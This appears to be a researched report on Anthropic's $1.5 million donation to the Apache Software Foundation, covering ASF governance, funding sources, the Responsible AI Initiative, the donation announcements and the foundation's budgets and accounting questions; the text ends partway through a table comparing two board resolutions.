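# Anthropic's $1.5 million donation to the Apache Software Foundation

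## The Apache Software Foundation and how it is paid for

On 7 April 2026 the Apache Software Foundation (ASF), a US non-profit that hosts several hundred open source projects, announced a $1.5 million donation from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. The ASF said the money would support its infrastructure, security and community. A day later it described the same money as initial funding for a Responsible AI Initiative with a goal of $10 million. Alpha-Omega, which funds security work on open source software, is contributing another $250,000 to the initiative.

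Open source software has code that anyone may read, use, change and pass on under a public licence. Nobody has to pay for a copy, so its maintainers need another way to cover their costs. The ASF grew out of one such program, the Apache HTTP Server, which delivers web pages to browsers. According to the ASF's *How it works*, a loose group of people who shared an interest in an earlier web server traded fixes by email, gradually made their own version, and gave direct access to the code to anyone whose work had earned it. Other groups formed around related programs and adopted the first group's habits. The foundation was set up in 1999 as a corporation to supply hardware, accept donations, protect volunteers from lawsuits and defend the Apache name.

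Counts of the foundation's projects vary. The most recent is 308, plus 24 candidates in the Incubator, the programme through which new projects enter. The foundation's president gave these figures in the ASF's *About The Turntable Under the Show*, published on 16 November 2026. The ASF's *FY2026 Annual Report*, which covers the financial year to April 2026, gives 302. *Does Acting Like Good Guys Actually Make Anthropic Good Guys?*, a FOSS Force news article about the donation, gives "350 or so".

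### What the projects do

Several of the best-known projects deal with data. Kafka carries streams of data between applications. Spark processes datasets too large for one computer by splitting the work among many. Airflow starts automated jobs in the right order and at the right time. Cassandra is a database that spreads records over many machines so that it keeps running when one fails.

An AI model needs a lot of data handling around it, which these projects can provide, though none of them is itself a model. An online shop that trains a model to recommend products might use Kafka to collect customers' clicks as they happen, Spark to clean them and match them with past purchases, and Airflow to repeat the process every night. Cassandra could store the recommendations until a customer returns, and the HTTP Server could receive the customer's request.

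On its *Responsible AI Initiative* page, which invites sponsors, the ASF calls its projects the "backbone" of today's AI ecosystem. That word is promotional and doesn't measure how much AI depends on them. The more modest claim that AI developers commonly use these programs is easy to accept. More than two years before Anthropic's gift, *Open Source and AI* (2023), a blog post from OpenLogic, which sells support for open source software, explained how to use Cassandra, Kafka and Spark for AI.

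### Who decides

Each project answers to a Project Management Committee (PMC), a group of volunteers who set its technical direction and vote on its releases. There were 208 PMCs in November 2026, fewer than the number of projects, because one committee can look after several. Someone who contributes useful code or documentation may become a committer, with the right to change the project's code directly, and the PMC may later elect that committer as a member.

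Everyday decisions need only a few votes in favour and none against. A PMC member who votes against a proposal has to explain why in detail or offer an alternative, and the group then looks for a version everyone can accept. Releases need a formal vote of the PMC, partly because the foundation can more easily protect volunteers from lawsuits if each release is the act of a whole community rather than of the person who uploaded it.

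The foundation belongs to its roughly 1,200 members, 852 of whom are active. They are individuals, and their position resembles that of shareholders. They elect new members from among the committers, and elected 45 new members in the year to April 2026. They also elect a board of nine directors every year. Three of the nine on the ASF's current list did not serve in the previous financial year. The board appoints the president and other executive officers, all unpaid. It also creates the PMCs and can dissolve them, but it leaves technical decisions to each committee.

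The ASF bars corporations from taking part directly in the management of projects or in any other governance. A programmer at Google or IBM who sits on a PMC does so as an individual, and the role is not tied to the job. The same rules apply to donors, so Anthropic's $1.5 million gives it no seat or vote. In its overview of governance, the ASF says that "sponsors are not part of corporate governance" and that sponsorship earns a company's employees no standing in the foundation or its projects.

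The ASF's term for the principle is vendor neutrality. The ASF's *Vendor Neutrality*, a set of training slides, has the definition: no one company or sponsor controls an Apache project. Influence should come from contribution, whoever the contributor works for, and decisions should come out of open discussion on the project's mailing lists. The slides also list signs of trouble, among them:

- a chair and a PMC majority who share an employer
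- decisions that colleagues reach inside a company and then announce on the list
- a roadmap that follows one company's product cycle

A project in the Incubator that shows these signs may wait longer for full status. The board may also scrutinize an established PMC more closely if most of its members have the same employer.

Some projects fall short of this principle in practice. An undated message to the foundation's members, also headed *Vendor Neutrality*, described more and more projects as "very obviously dominated by one company", usually without any malice on the company's part. The obvious way for a company to gain that kind of influence over a project such as Kafka is to hire people who work on it. The ASF's rules don't forbid this, but they require those people to act for the project while they work on it. In the ASF's *Success at Apache*, a developer of Tomcat, an Apache server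 for Java web applications, reported working on it in free time for the first five years or so, while some colleagues worked on it on their employers' orders. The developer wrote that all of them owed their loyalty to the community. The ban on seats for donors therefore blocks only one of the ways a company might gain influence.

The Linux Foundation, which supports the Linux operating system and many other projects, admits companies as members. Its full members are organisations, which pay dues in one of three classes. Under the Linux Foundation's *Bylaws* (2024), each member in the top class, Platinum, appoints one director, up to a total of twenty. The Gold members together elect three directors and the Silver members one, and the board may add up to five more at large. A Platinum director must be an employee, officer or director of the company that made the appointment, and loses the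 seat when that company's membership ends. If every seat were filled, the paying members would choose 24 of the 29 directors.

The ASF is a public charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, while the Linux Foundation falls under section 501(c)(6), the category for business associations. The biggest difference between them is size. FOSS Force put the Linux Foundation's annual budget at about $300 million, more than a hundred times the ASF's. Part of the reason may be that companies will pay for a seat on the Linux Foundation's board. The ASF can offer a sponsor a logo on a web page, a joint press release and thanks.

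### What the foundation pays for

The ASF spends about 70 percent of its money on infrastructure, according to *ASF Sponsorship 2026*, its brochure for prospective donors. This includes the services that all projects share: code repositories, mailing lists, bug trackers, web servers, and the machines that automatically build and test software. Volunteers do most things at the ASF, but these services have to work at all hours, so the foundation hires system administrators on contract. It also pays for accounting, legal advice, publicity, conferences, and travel grants for people who could not otherwise attend.

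Anyone can report a suspected vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could use, to the ASF's central Security Committee. A paid administrator and a team of volunteers sort the reports and follow each case through with the PMC concerned. In 2021 a severe flaw came to light in Log4j, an Apache program that most Java applications use to keep logs, and it put potentially billions of devices at risk. The ASF used sponsorship funds to hire consultants who prepared its representatives for a US Senate committee hearing about the flaw in February 2022.

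The foundation does not pay anyone to write its projects' code. Everyone who writes it counts as a volunteer, though many earn a salary for this work from companies that use the software. The closest thing to an exception is the ASF Tooling Initiative, for which the foundation has hired two contractors to work on a shared platform that helps every project check and publish its releases.

This limits how the foundation can use any gift. Anthropic's money could pay for servers, staff, or AI tools that look for flaws in Spark, but the ASF's rules don't allow it to pay a programmer to fix those flaws. Repairs are left to Spark's volunteers and their employers.

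### Where the money comes from

The ASF takes no government funding. In an ordinary year its main source of income is general sponsorship by companies, which supplied 88 percent of revenue in the year before the Anthropic gift. The ASF's *Our Sponsorship Program* lists four levels: Platinum at $125,000 a year, Gold at $50,000, Silver at $25,000 and Bronze at $6,000. Sponsors at higher levels get larger, better-placed logos and more publicity. Each sponsorship lasts a year, and the foundation asks the sponsor to renew two months before it ends. The ASF's *Our Sponsors* lists Apple, Amazon Web Services, Google, Huawei, Meta and Microsoft among the Platinum sponsors. Anthropic's $1.5 million equals twelve years of Platinum sponsorship.

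General sponsorship goes into a common fund, and the foundation decides how to spend it. Sponsors may provide up to a quarter of a sponsorship's value in services instead of cash. Individuals, and companies that do not want to become sponsors, can give any amount, once or at regular intervals. Some employers match their staff's donations. Conferences bring in a little more from tickets and event sponsors.

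Targeted sponsorship is money or help for a named purpose. Traditionally it has meant gifts in kind, such as cloud computing, legal services, a hackathon for one project, or travel costs for people attending a conference. The ASF must approve each offer in advance and turns some down, because a service that no project needs is a burden. It also asks targeted sponsors to commit for at least three years, so that a project does not come to depend on a service that then disappears.

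In recent years the foundation has added a type of targeted sponsorship that it calls an ASF Initiative. For each one, the ASF designs a programme for the whole foundation and then looks for donors to pay for it. The Tooling Initiative was the first, and the Responsible AI Initiative came next.

The type of gift determines how freely the ASF can use the money. It can spend contributions to its general fund on whatever it needs. Targeted donations are for a specific purpose, but according to the ASF's 2026 brochure, any funds unused after twelve months move into the general fund. The brochure gives this rule under targeted sponsorship and does not repeat it under initiatives, although it classes initiatives as a form of targeted sponsorship. If the rule does cover initiatives, any unused part of a donation to a three-year programme could move into the general fund after the first year, where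 it would be harder to trace.

### Anthropic and Alpha-Omega

Anthropic is a for-profit AI developer that describes itself as an AI safety company. It is a public benefit corporation, a status companies choose to balance financial goals with social impact. *Anthropic announces 'Claude Corps' to teach nonprofits to use AI more effectively* (Gamboa, 2026) gave the company's June 2026 valuation as $965 billion.

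Alpha-Omega is a Linux Foundation project that makes grants for the security of open source software. Google and Microsoft established it in February 2022 with $5 million, according to Alpha-Omega's *Reports*, and it now has an annual budget of more than $7 million. It had previously given the ASF seed funding for the release platform that the Tooling Initiative is building. Alpha-Omega names Anthropic as one of its eight backers, alongside Amazon Web Services, Citi, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, so some of the $250,000 it gave in April 2026 may also have come from Anthropic.

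## What was announced in April 2026

Anthropic and the ASF described the $1.5 million donation in three ways within two days. On Tuesday 7 April, the ASF presented it as help with the foundation's general running costs, and Anthropic as help for open source maintainers who would soon have many more security flaws to deal with. On Wednesday, the ASF called it the first money for the Responsible AI Initiative.

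### The donation release

In Tuesday's release, the ASF said the donation would help fund several things, including build systems, security processes, project services and community support, which are ordinary costs for the foundation. The ASF didn't say how much would go to each or mention a new programme. It brought up AI mainly as a reason its services matter more than before, since AI is speeding up software development.

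Vitaly Gudanets, Anthropic's chief information security officer, said the company donated because AI is "built on decades of open source infrastructure", which has to stay stable, secure and independent. On this account, Anthropic was paying to maintain something it relies on. Ruth Suehle, the ASF's president, made a more general case and did not mention AI. Most people never notice open source software while it works, and Suehle argued that it keeps working only because every part of the industry continues to invest in neutral infrastructure.

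In the ASF's list of costs, "infrastructure" means the foundation's shared services, which would include a new build server. Gudanets used the word for the open source programs themselves, so a security review of Kafka would benefit infrastructure only in that sense.

Journalists who saw only this release had no reason to expect a new AI programme. FOSS Force explained in its first article on the gift that most donations to the ASF go into a general fund for all its projects. The It's FOSS article *Anthropic Just Handed Apache $1.5M to Secure the Open Source Stack* emphasised security.

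### Project Glasswing

Anthropic described the gift in a single sentence of a much larger announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026). The announcement introduced a programme that gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company had not released to the public, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers found them.

According to Anthropic, the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in a few weeks. One was 27 years old and in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security. Another was 16 years old and in FFmpeg, which many other programs use to process video. Automated tests had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without catching the problem. Anthropic expected other AI models to reach the same level soon, including models whose developers might be less careful about who could use them.

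This gives the donation a more urgent purpose than running costs. If a model can find flaws much faster than people can, the people who maintain the software have more reports to check and more repairs to make. Anthropic said it was giving money so that maintainers could "respond to this changing landscape". It committed:

- up to $100 million in usage credits, which let organisations in the programme run Mythos Preview without paying
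- $2.5 million in cash for Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), another security project of the Linux Foundation
- $1.5 million in cash for the ASF

The ASF received three-eighths of the $4 million in cash. The $100 million in credits is a maximum, and credits can't pay for a server or a contractor. Anthropic also extended access to more than 40 organisations besides its launch partners, but didn't name them in the announcement. The launch partners it named included the Linux Foundation but not the ASF. Individual maintainers could apply for access through a separate programme, Claude for Open Source.

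In *Introducing Project Glasswing*, Jim Zemlin (2026), the Linux Foundation's chief executive, gave the same sums and purpose. He added that maintainers were already under more stress than ever, partly because of a growing number of proposed code changes and bug reports, many of them written by AI. He hoped that AI models would also take over some of the repair work by drafting patches. His account is useful as a statement of the partners' intentions, but it isn't independent confirmation of where the ASF's money would go, because the Linux Foundation was a partner in the programme and the $2.5 million went through it.

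The ASF's rule against paying people to write its projects' code limits how it can use the money to help maintainers. The project team responsible for Log4j soon asked how far this rule extends. It wanted to use targeted sponsorship money to pay Project Management Committee members for sorting security reports, managing releases and writing documentation, according to the ASF's *Board of Directors Meeting Minutes May 20, 2026*. The fundraising team asked the board for guidance because the ASF had long avoided anything that might look like paying for development. It did not connect the request with Anthropic's gift, but the ASF would face the same question if it wanted to spend Anthropic's money on maintainers' time.

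### The initiative release

On Wednesday the ASF launched the Responsible AI Initiative, which it said was seeded by Anthropic's $1.5 million charitable contribution. With another $250,000 from Alpha-Omega, the ASF had commitments for 17.5 percent of its $10 million goal. It said the initiative would run for at least three years.

Sally Khudairi, the ASF's vice president for sponsor relations, explained it by saying that AI systems around the world depend on Apache projects, so the projects most deeply embedded in those systems should have better access to the AI models and other resources they need to stay secure, transparent and governed in the public interest. Gudanets had made much the same point about AI's dependence on open source a day earlier, but Khudairi concluded more specifically that the ASF should obtain AI models for its projects.

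The ASF promised three kinds of support:

- **AI models and tools.** Projects would get access to existing language and code models. The ASF also wanted to try these models in its central security work and in the Tooling Initiative's release platform.
- **Help for AI-related projects.** The ASF would help projects that AI developers use, from data pipelines to deep learning software, to support AI systems that are ready for everyday use.
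- **Events and community work.** The plans included a Responsible AI track at Community Over Code, the ASF's annual conference, as well as hackathons, meetups and possibly scholarships and travel support.

The release gave no budget for any of these and did not list the projects that would benefit. It also named no one to run the initiative. The ASF appointed Jeff Genender to do so, as vice president, in July. The release invited other companies, explicitly including AI providers, to contribute money, models or tools, so Anthropic's competitors could join on the same terms.

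The ASF had raised money this way once before. In March 2025 it launched the Tooling Initiative, also with seed money, and asked other donors to help cover the $500,000 that the work would add to its annual budget (Apache Software Foundation, 2025). It said then that it was planning more initiatives, but its examples concerned European and US security requirements and did not include AI.

### How far the descriptions agree

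The table compares some uses of the money that at least one of the announcements would support.

| Possible use | ASF, 7 April | Anthropic, 7 April | ASF, 8 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build systems and project services | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Security work | Yes | Yes | Yes, with AI models |
| Access to AI models | Not mentioned | Yes, but separate from the cash | Yes |
| Development of AI-related projects | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes |
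| Events and community work | Yes, as "community support" | Not mentioned | Yes |

Security is the only purpose listed in all three columns. Buying an AI tool to help the ASF's security team separate real vulnerabilities from mistaken reports would fit every announcement. A new build server would fit only Tuesday's release. A workshop on training models with Spark would fit Wednesday's very well, but it would do little for a maintainer with a backlog of unread security reports.

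The two ASF releases have less in common on infrastructure than their wording suggests. Wednesday's release often refers to "open infrastructure", but mostly in Gudanets's broad sense of the programs that AI runs on. Although the release platform is a shared service, the ASF said when it launched the Tooling Initiative that the new products would be separate from the tools its infrastructure team develops.

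The announcements are still compatible, since a gift of this size can pay for several things and "security, infrastructure and community" is broad enough to cover much of what the initiative promised. But if the whole $1.5 million belongs to the initiative, the ordinary build systems that the ASF listed first on Tuesday would get money only if the initiative chose to fund them.

After the launch, the ASF used Wednesday's description of the donation. Its *ASF Plus One Newsletter* (2026) for April described the $1.5 million as backing for the initiative and did not mention the earlier list of running costs. In a letter in the same issue, Suehle wrote that the initiative would strengthen the security and openness of the infrastructure behind AI. This was a much narrower case than the one Suehle had made in the donation release.

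### Did the ASF repurpose the money?

FOSS Force's *Apache Spins Anthropic’s $1.5M Into ‘Responsible AI’ Initiative* argued that an infrastructure grant had "quietly" become seed money for the initiative. The article noted that Tuesday's release did not mention the initiative, and that the ASF announced it at about the time FOSS Force was publishing its first story.

FOSS Force was right about the omission. The ASF must have known on Tuesday what it would announce on Wednesday, since the launch involved a second donor and press staff at three organisations. Its marketing team later reported working in April with Anthropic's public relations staff on the donation release, and with both Anthropic's and Alpha-Omega's on the initiative release. According to the ASF's May minutes, the team handled a lot of "embargoed news" that month, meaning news that the parties agree to hold back until a set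 time.

The board minutes make it unlikely that Anthropic gave the money for one purpose and the ASF then used it for another, which is another possible reading of "quietly become". However, the minutes don't fully settle what happened.

The earliest possible reference to the donation is in the ASF's *Board of Directors Meeting Minutes February 18, 2026*, which records that the president and the fundraising team asked for a closed session to present a sponsorship proposal. The matter was urgent because they were due to talk to the potential sponsor again that Friday. *Board of Directors Meeting Minutes March 18, 2026* records an eleven-minute closed session in which the fundraising team updated the newly elected board on the same proposal. The board made no decision at either meeting. The fundraising team also reported in March that it was negotiating a new targeted sponsorship.

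The ASF did not name the sponsor in either set of minutes. The dates would fit Anthropic or another company, and the fundraising team was discussing several sponsorships at the time. So the proposal isn't good evidence that Anthropic's gift was already in preparation in February.

The ASF invoiced Anthropic for the $1.5 million in March, so the two organisations had agreed on the gift at least a week before they announced it. In the ASF's *Board of Directors Meeting Minutes April 15, 2026*, the treasurer described the gift as a contribution "to the Responsible AI Initiative" and reported that the money had not yet arrived. Anthropic paid later in April. The fundraising team called the gift the largest single cash contribution the ASF had ever received.

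Anthropic's press staff helped prepare the launch of the initiative, and Anthropic seems to have paid the invoice after the launch. If the company had wanted its money spent on build servers and thought the ASF was diverting it, it had an obvious chance to object before paying. It is much more likely that Anthropic knew about the initiative and accepted it as a use for the gift.

FOSS Force made the same argument about Alpha-Omega's $250,000. The argument is even weaker there, because the ASF announced that donation together with the initiative and had not presented it in Tuesday's release as money for anything else.

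On 7 April Anthropic wrote that it had "donated" the $1.5 million, but the ASF's treasurer was still waiting for it when reporting to the board's meeting on 15 April. The delay did no harm, because the payment came, but it shows that a press release is good evidence of what an organisation promised publicly, and when, and weaker evidence that anyone has paid. The same caution applies to the ASF's "$10M" headline, which refers to a target, and to every use of the money described in the two releases, since these were plans and the ASF had not yet spent any of the gift.

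The minutes don't show what purpose Anthropic and the ASF had agreed on when the ASF sent the invoice. The treasurer's description comes from April, and the minutes include neither the invoice nor a gift agreement. At the April meeting, Suehle thanked those who had made the initiative and its donations happen, and called it "a lot of work pulled together very quickly". The initiative, launched a week earlier, was also on the agenda for discussion, but nothing was recorded under that heading. In May, the fundraising team wrote that it had secured the contribution and "used those funds to seed" the initiative, while the treasurer was still asking whether to track the spending separately.

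All this is consistent with a gift that began as general support and had a programme added within a few weeks. It is equally consistent with a plan that included the initiative from the start and had to be ready in time for Project Glasswing. In the first case, "repurposed" would fairly describe what happened in March, though Anthropic would have known about the change when it was made, before paying.

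The embargo may explain why the ASF issued two releases. Anthropic was going to mention the gift on 7 April, so the ASF needed something to publish that day, and it may have wanted to announce the initiative on a day when Project Glasswing would not overshadow it. The ASF gave no reason in the releases or the minutes, so this is a guess. If it is correct, what FOSS Force noticed was the result of a publicity schedule rather than a change of plan.

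## What the budget and accounts show

The ASF's financial year ends on 30 April. Because Anthropic paid in April 2026, the whole $1.5 million counts as income for the 2026 financial year, but nearly all the spending it could support comes after that year ends. The 2026 accounts therefore help show how big the gift was, but the 2027 budget, which the board approved a week after the announcements, is a better guide to what the foundation wanted money for.

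### The size of the gift

The figures below come from the financial statement in the ASF's annual report and the budget in its April minutes. The third column of figures shows the 2026 accounts minus Anthropic's $1.5 million. This assumes the ASF would have spent the same amount without the gift, which is reasonable because the money came late in the year.

| US$ thousand | 2025 | 2026 | 2026 without the gift | 2027 budget |
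|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 2,081 | 3,874 | 2,374 | 2,640 |
| of which sponsorship | 1,830 | 1,900 | 1,900 | 2,320 |
| of which donations | 112 | 1,755 | 255 | 100 |
| Expenses | 2,279 | 2,509 | 2,509 | 3,407 |
| of which staffing and infrastructure | 1,465 | 1,688 | 1,688 | 2,661 |
| Income minus expenses | −198 | 1,364 | −136 | −766 |

A regional news article, MyChesCo's *Apache Revenue Jumps as AI, Security Spending Expands* (2026), correctly reported that the ASF's revenue grew by about 86 percent in 2026 and that a loss became a surplus of $1.45 million. Anthropic's gift accounts for about 84 percent of that growth. Without it, revenue would have grown by 14 percent and the ASF would have lost about $50,000, even after interest and gains on its reserve, compared with a loss of $114,000 the year before.

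The gift made an even bigger difference to the foundation's cash, which rose from $2.88 million to $3.74 million over the year. Without Anthropic's payment, cash would have fallen by about $644,000, much more than the $50,000 loss, mainly because the ASF held less money that sponsors had paid in advance. The foundation would still have had about $2.2 million in cash and another $2.2 million in its operating reserve, so it was not close to running out.

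These accounts warrant some caution because the annual report includes no auditor's opinion. In February the treasurer told the board that the foundation was "definitely in need of" an audit, according to the ASF's minutes. The audit began in June, and the treasurer expected it to take about two months. The audit could change some of the smaller figures, but probably not the comparison with the gift, whose size is undisputed.

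The ASF budgeted for $2,640,350 in income and $3,406,650 in expenses for 2027. Anthropic's gift equals 57 percent of that income and 44 percent of those expenses. It would cover all of the foundation's expenses for a little over five months, or its $1,969,260 staffing bill for about nine.

The ASF budgeted for expenses to rise 36 percent from the previous year. The planned increases in staffing and infrastructure add up to more than the overall rise because the foundation also planned to spend less on conferences. Infrastructure spending alone was to rise from $108,887 to $691,550.

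That jump is hard to interpret. The same line was $1.46 million in 2025. A year later most of that was gone and there was a new staffing line of $1.58 million, so the ASF had almost certainly moved its system administrators' pay from one line to the other. The $691,550 for 2027, a sixfold increase, is presumably for things other than pay, such as servers and software. It is unclear whether the increase is connected to Anthropic's gift, which the ASF had just presented as help with infrastructure. In the April minutes, the ASF gave no reason for the increase and said the budget did not yet include the initiative's money.

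The budget for security is only $6,000, although the gift was partly for security. The ASF also pays people to handle security reports, but their pay is probably in the staffing line instead.

### The gap in the 2027 budget

The ASF budgeted for a deficit of $766,300, about half the size of Anthropic's gift. According to a note in its April minutes, "the additional funding we have signed on will cover this", because most of the foundation's expense is staffing. According to another, the funding announced the week before for the Responsible AI Initiative is "not yet included anywhere here".

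The two notes seem to mean that Anthropic's money would fill the gap. They are next to each other, and Anthropic's gift is the only new funding of known size that was large enough. The ASF had also invoiced the gift by then, which is consistent with "signed on".

But if both notes refer to the same money, it is strange that the ASF described it differently in each and didn't mention the connection. The ASF also had other deals in progress. In April the fundraising team was bringing in a new targeted sponsor, renewing a large existing one, and waiting for two corporate contributions, one big enough for Platinum recognition and the other for Silver. In May, according to the ASF's minutes, the team was also arranging 2027 funding for the Tooling Initiative, including a new Platinum-level backer. The initiative pays contractors, so money for it would fit the remark about staffing.

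The ASF published no amounts for these deals, which weakens this second reading. The two corporate contributions would total only $150,000 if each were the minimum for its recognition level. The Platinum contribution may have been Anthropic's gift, since $1.5 million easily qualifies for that level and the fundraising team received the contribution at about the time Anthropic paid.

The minutes do not show whether Anthropic's gift will cover the deficit. If it does, just over half of the gift will pay for running costs that the ASF had already planned, leaving $733,700 for anything new. If other money covers the deficit, the full $1.5 million is available on top of the budget. The ASF could also have used its savings, so the deficit doesn't prove that it needed Anthropic's money to get through the year.

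### Restricted gifts and why money is fungible

A charity can spend an unrestricted gift on anything within its mission, but a restricted gift only on a particular purpose. A donor restricts a gift by attaching a condition or by answering an appeal for that purpose. A charity may also set unrestricted money aside for a project. Its board can later change that decision without asking the donor, although the money may look restricted from outside.

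Even a real restriction on a gift may have less effect than it seems to, because the recipient can shift its own money to other uses. Suppose a foundation plans to spend $600,000 of its own money on servers and $400,000 on conferences, and a donor then gives it $300,000 for servers only. The foundation spends the gift on servers, cuts its own spending on them to $300,000, and moves the $300,000 it saved to conferences. Servers still get $600,000, while conferences now get $700,000. The foundation's accounts would correctly show that it met the donor's condition, even though the gift only increased spending on conferences.

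A restriction has more effect when the foundation would otherwise have spent little or nothing on the purpose. If a donor paid for AI workshops that the foundation had no plans to hold, the money could not replace any of the foundation's own spending.

The ASF was going to spend heavily on infrastructure anyway, so a gift restricted to infrastructure would have freed an equal amount of its general funds. It would have been much harder to free those funds with a gift restricted to new AI tools.

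It is uncertain whether Anthropic placed any restrictions on its gift. The ASF's annual report lists $153,234 of "restricted donations" among its liabilities at the end of April 2026, only about $26,000 more than a year earlier. The initiative was three weeks old and could hardly have spent much, so this figure should have been at least ten times as large if the ASF had treated the $1.5 million as restricted in the same way. This suggests, but does not prove, that the ASF treated the gift as ordinary income. The ASF may have classified the gift provisionally while deciding how to account for it, and the auditors could reclassify it.

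The ASF's later descriptions of the gift do little to clarify whether it is restricted. The annual report describes the money as initial support for the initiative, but gives its purpose as "ASF infrastructure, security, and community operations". In November the president wrote that the ASF had accepted the gift "to support our infrastructure work" and had launched the initiative shortly after, as the ASF's review of the year records. So the ASF did not keep to the description it had adopted after the launch. If the gift is restricted to the purposes in the annual report, the restriction would rule out very little, because those purposes cover most of what the foundation does.

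### Whether to track the spending

In April the treasurer asked the board whether it wanted to track spending "explicitly against this contribution". This would mean marking each relevant expense, such as a contractor's invoice or an AI subscription, as paid for by Anthropic's gift. The treasurer thought this was "mostly feasible, but complicated", and noted that the ASF had usually done it only for donations with a specific target.

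That precedent leaves it unclear whether the ASF would track the gift separately. The ASF called the initiative "a targeted sponsorship effort" in its launch release, which would be a reason to do so. But in May the fundraising team reported the gift under individual donations and corporate giving instead of targeted sponsorship, and the annual report counts it as a public donation. The ASF would normally mix a gift classified that way with its other funds.

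The treasurer raised the matter again in May, asking whether the ASF intended to charge particular expenses to accounts for the initiative. If so, the treasurer wrote, it should set up those accounts soon. The board recorded no answer at either meeting.

The ASF's *Board of Directors Meeting Minutes June 17, 2026* do not answer the question either. The treasurer reported that people responsible for spending would start to receive detailed monthly data on it. That should make it easier to see what each part of the foundation buys, but not which donation paid for it. In July the board created the office that runs the initiative. The resolution, in the ASF's *Special Board of Directors Meeting Minutes July 22, 2026*, set no budget for the office and did not mention how to account for its money. The board may have settled these matters since then, or in private.

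There are good reasons not to track how Anthropic's money is spent. The ASF budgeted only $45,140 for its treasury in 2027, its treasurer is a volunteer, and it sometimes falls behind on routine paperwork. In May its brand team discovered that Delaware, where the ASF is registered, listed it as delinquent because it had missed an annual filing deadline. Tracking would also involve some arbitrary choices. If a security contractor spends a morning testing an AI tool and an afternoon answering email, somebody has to decide how much of the day Anthropic paid for.

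However, the ASF has more reason to track this gift than most. It has asked other donors to contribute $8.25 million more to the same initiative, and they may reasonably want to know what the first $1.5 million bought. The ASF also has a rule that unused targeted funds move to its general fund after twelve months. If that rule applies to the initiative, the ASF would need tracking to know how much of Anthropic's money was left in April 2027.

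Tracking would show which bills the ASF assigned to the gift but not what the ASF did differently because of it, just as the accounts in the server example would not show the extra money for conferences. The 2027 budget may be more useful for that than a separate account. The ASF drew it up before adding the initiative's money, so it gives a rough idea of what the foundation intended to do anyway. If the 2027 accounts show much higher spending than the budget, and the excess is on AI tools or security, the gift probably paid for something new. If spending is close to the budget and the deficit has disappeared, the gift probably helped pay for ordinary operations. This test is imperfect because the ASF already knew about the gift when it approved the budget and may have planned to spend more as a result.

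### What donated money can't easily buy

The ASF's practice is not to pay for development, but some work is hard to classify. The Log4j team, formally the Logging Services PMC, requested payment for its members to sort security reports, manage releases and write documentation. Managing a release means assembling a new version, running the vote on it and publishing it. None of these tasks is programming in the narrow sense, but a project needs most of them to get a security fix to its users.

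The ASF's policy on targeted sponsorship neither clearly allows these payments nor forbids them. According to the ASF's May minutes, they are among the uses that "have merit to be discussed further". The fundraising team also asked the board what the ASF would have to do to avoid trouble over "private benefit or inurement".

In US tax law, inurement means that a charity's income goes to insiders, such as people who control how it spends its money. Private benefit is broader and covers advantages to anyone outside the group that the charity is meant to serve. A charity may still pay a fair price for work that serves its mission, and the ASF already pays its system administrators. The Logging request is awkward because PMC members would receive money that their own committee had asked for. The fundraising team pointed out that the sums were small compared with the ASF's earnings, but small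 payments to insiders can also be improper. The usual remedy is to have someone independent set the rates and approve the payments, which would be manageable for one project but a lot of work for 200 committees.

The other concern is neutrality. A targeted sponsor can choose which project to support. If its money paid the people who run the project, they might hesitate to reject the sponsor's proposals, and unpaid members might wonder why they were still doing similar work for nothing. But many PMC members are already paid by a company with an interest in the project. Payment through the foundation, at a rate the company doesn't set, would arguably leave them more independent. It would also help projects whose members have no employer willing to pay for dull but necessary jobs.

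The ASF's central security team took on another part-time contractor on 1 March 2026. The contractor started before Anthropic paid, so the appointment isn't evidence of how the ASF used the gift. It does show that the ASF will pay someone to sort reports for all projects, whereas the Logging team had to ask whether it could pay its own members to sort reports about Log4j. The difference matters because the central team can discard spam and obvious mistakes, but often only somebody who knows Log4j well can tell whether a subtle report is correct.

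This limits how the ASF can use Anthropic's gift. At an illustrative rate of $75 an hour, $1.5 million would pay for 20,000 hours of work, or about ten people for a year. If maintainers are short of time, paying for that work might be the most direct way to use the money, but the ASF can't readily do so under its current practice. The board recorded no decision on the Logging request in May or June.

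### Progress towards $10 million

The ASF has made little visible progress towards its target since the launch. Its annual report named the same two donors as in April, Anthropic and Alpha-Omega, who together have committed $1.75 million. The president mentioned no other cash gift when discussing the initiative in the ASF's November review. The fundraising team's section of the June minutes was blank, so a smaller donation could have gone unreported, but the ASF issued a press release for each of the first two donors and would probably have publicised another large donation.

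The ASF did receive at least one offer of help in another form. In its June minutes, the marketing team reported approving an announcement about a "MiMo 100T Token Grant". MiMo is a family of AI models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, and tokens are the units of text providers use to measure usage, so this was presumably a grant of access to AI. The minutes give no value for the grant, which would not add to the ASF's cash.

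Even the original $1.75 million may not have arrived in full by the end of April. Apart from Anthropic's gift, the ASF counted $254,575 in donations for the year. If that included Alpha-Omega's $250,000, everyone else gave only $4,575, but the fundraising team's April and May reports alone list $6,272 in online donations. Alpha-Omega may have paid some or all of its share later, or the ASF may have entered it under another heading.

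The $10 million target is ambitious for an organisation of this size. Spread over three years, the shortest period the ASF has mentioned, it would come to $3.3 million a year, which is more than the foundation's budgeted income for 2027 and almost as much as its total planned spending.

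## How the Responsible AI Initiative was set up and what it does

In April 2026, the Responsible AI Initiative had money but nobody formally in charge of it. The board took three meetings to appoint someone and approved a smaller structure than the one it first considered.

### From a committee to a single office

On 17 June the board considered a resolution to create a vice president for Responsible AI and a committee of 16 people. The ASF's *Create the Responsible AI Executive Committee* (2026) named Jeff Genender as vice president and a member of the committee. The proposed committee also included three of the board's nine directors, the vice president for sponsor relations, Sally Khudairi, and the head of the Tooling Initiative, Dave Fisher. The directors postponed the resolution. They postponed it again on 15 July, according to the ASF's *Board Meetings Schedule*.

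A week later, the board held a seven-minute special meeting on this subject alone. The ASF's minutes record that the six directors present voted unanimously to appoint Genender to an office with different duties and no committee.

| | Tabled on 17 June | Approved on 22 July |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Vice president and 16-member committee | Vice president only |
| Main duty | Give the foundation and its PMCs access to AI models and tools | Establish, promote and coordinate policies and best practices for using AI within the foundation |
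| Other duties | Support for projects, community engagement and "global participation" | Coordinate the management of AI models and agents |

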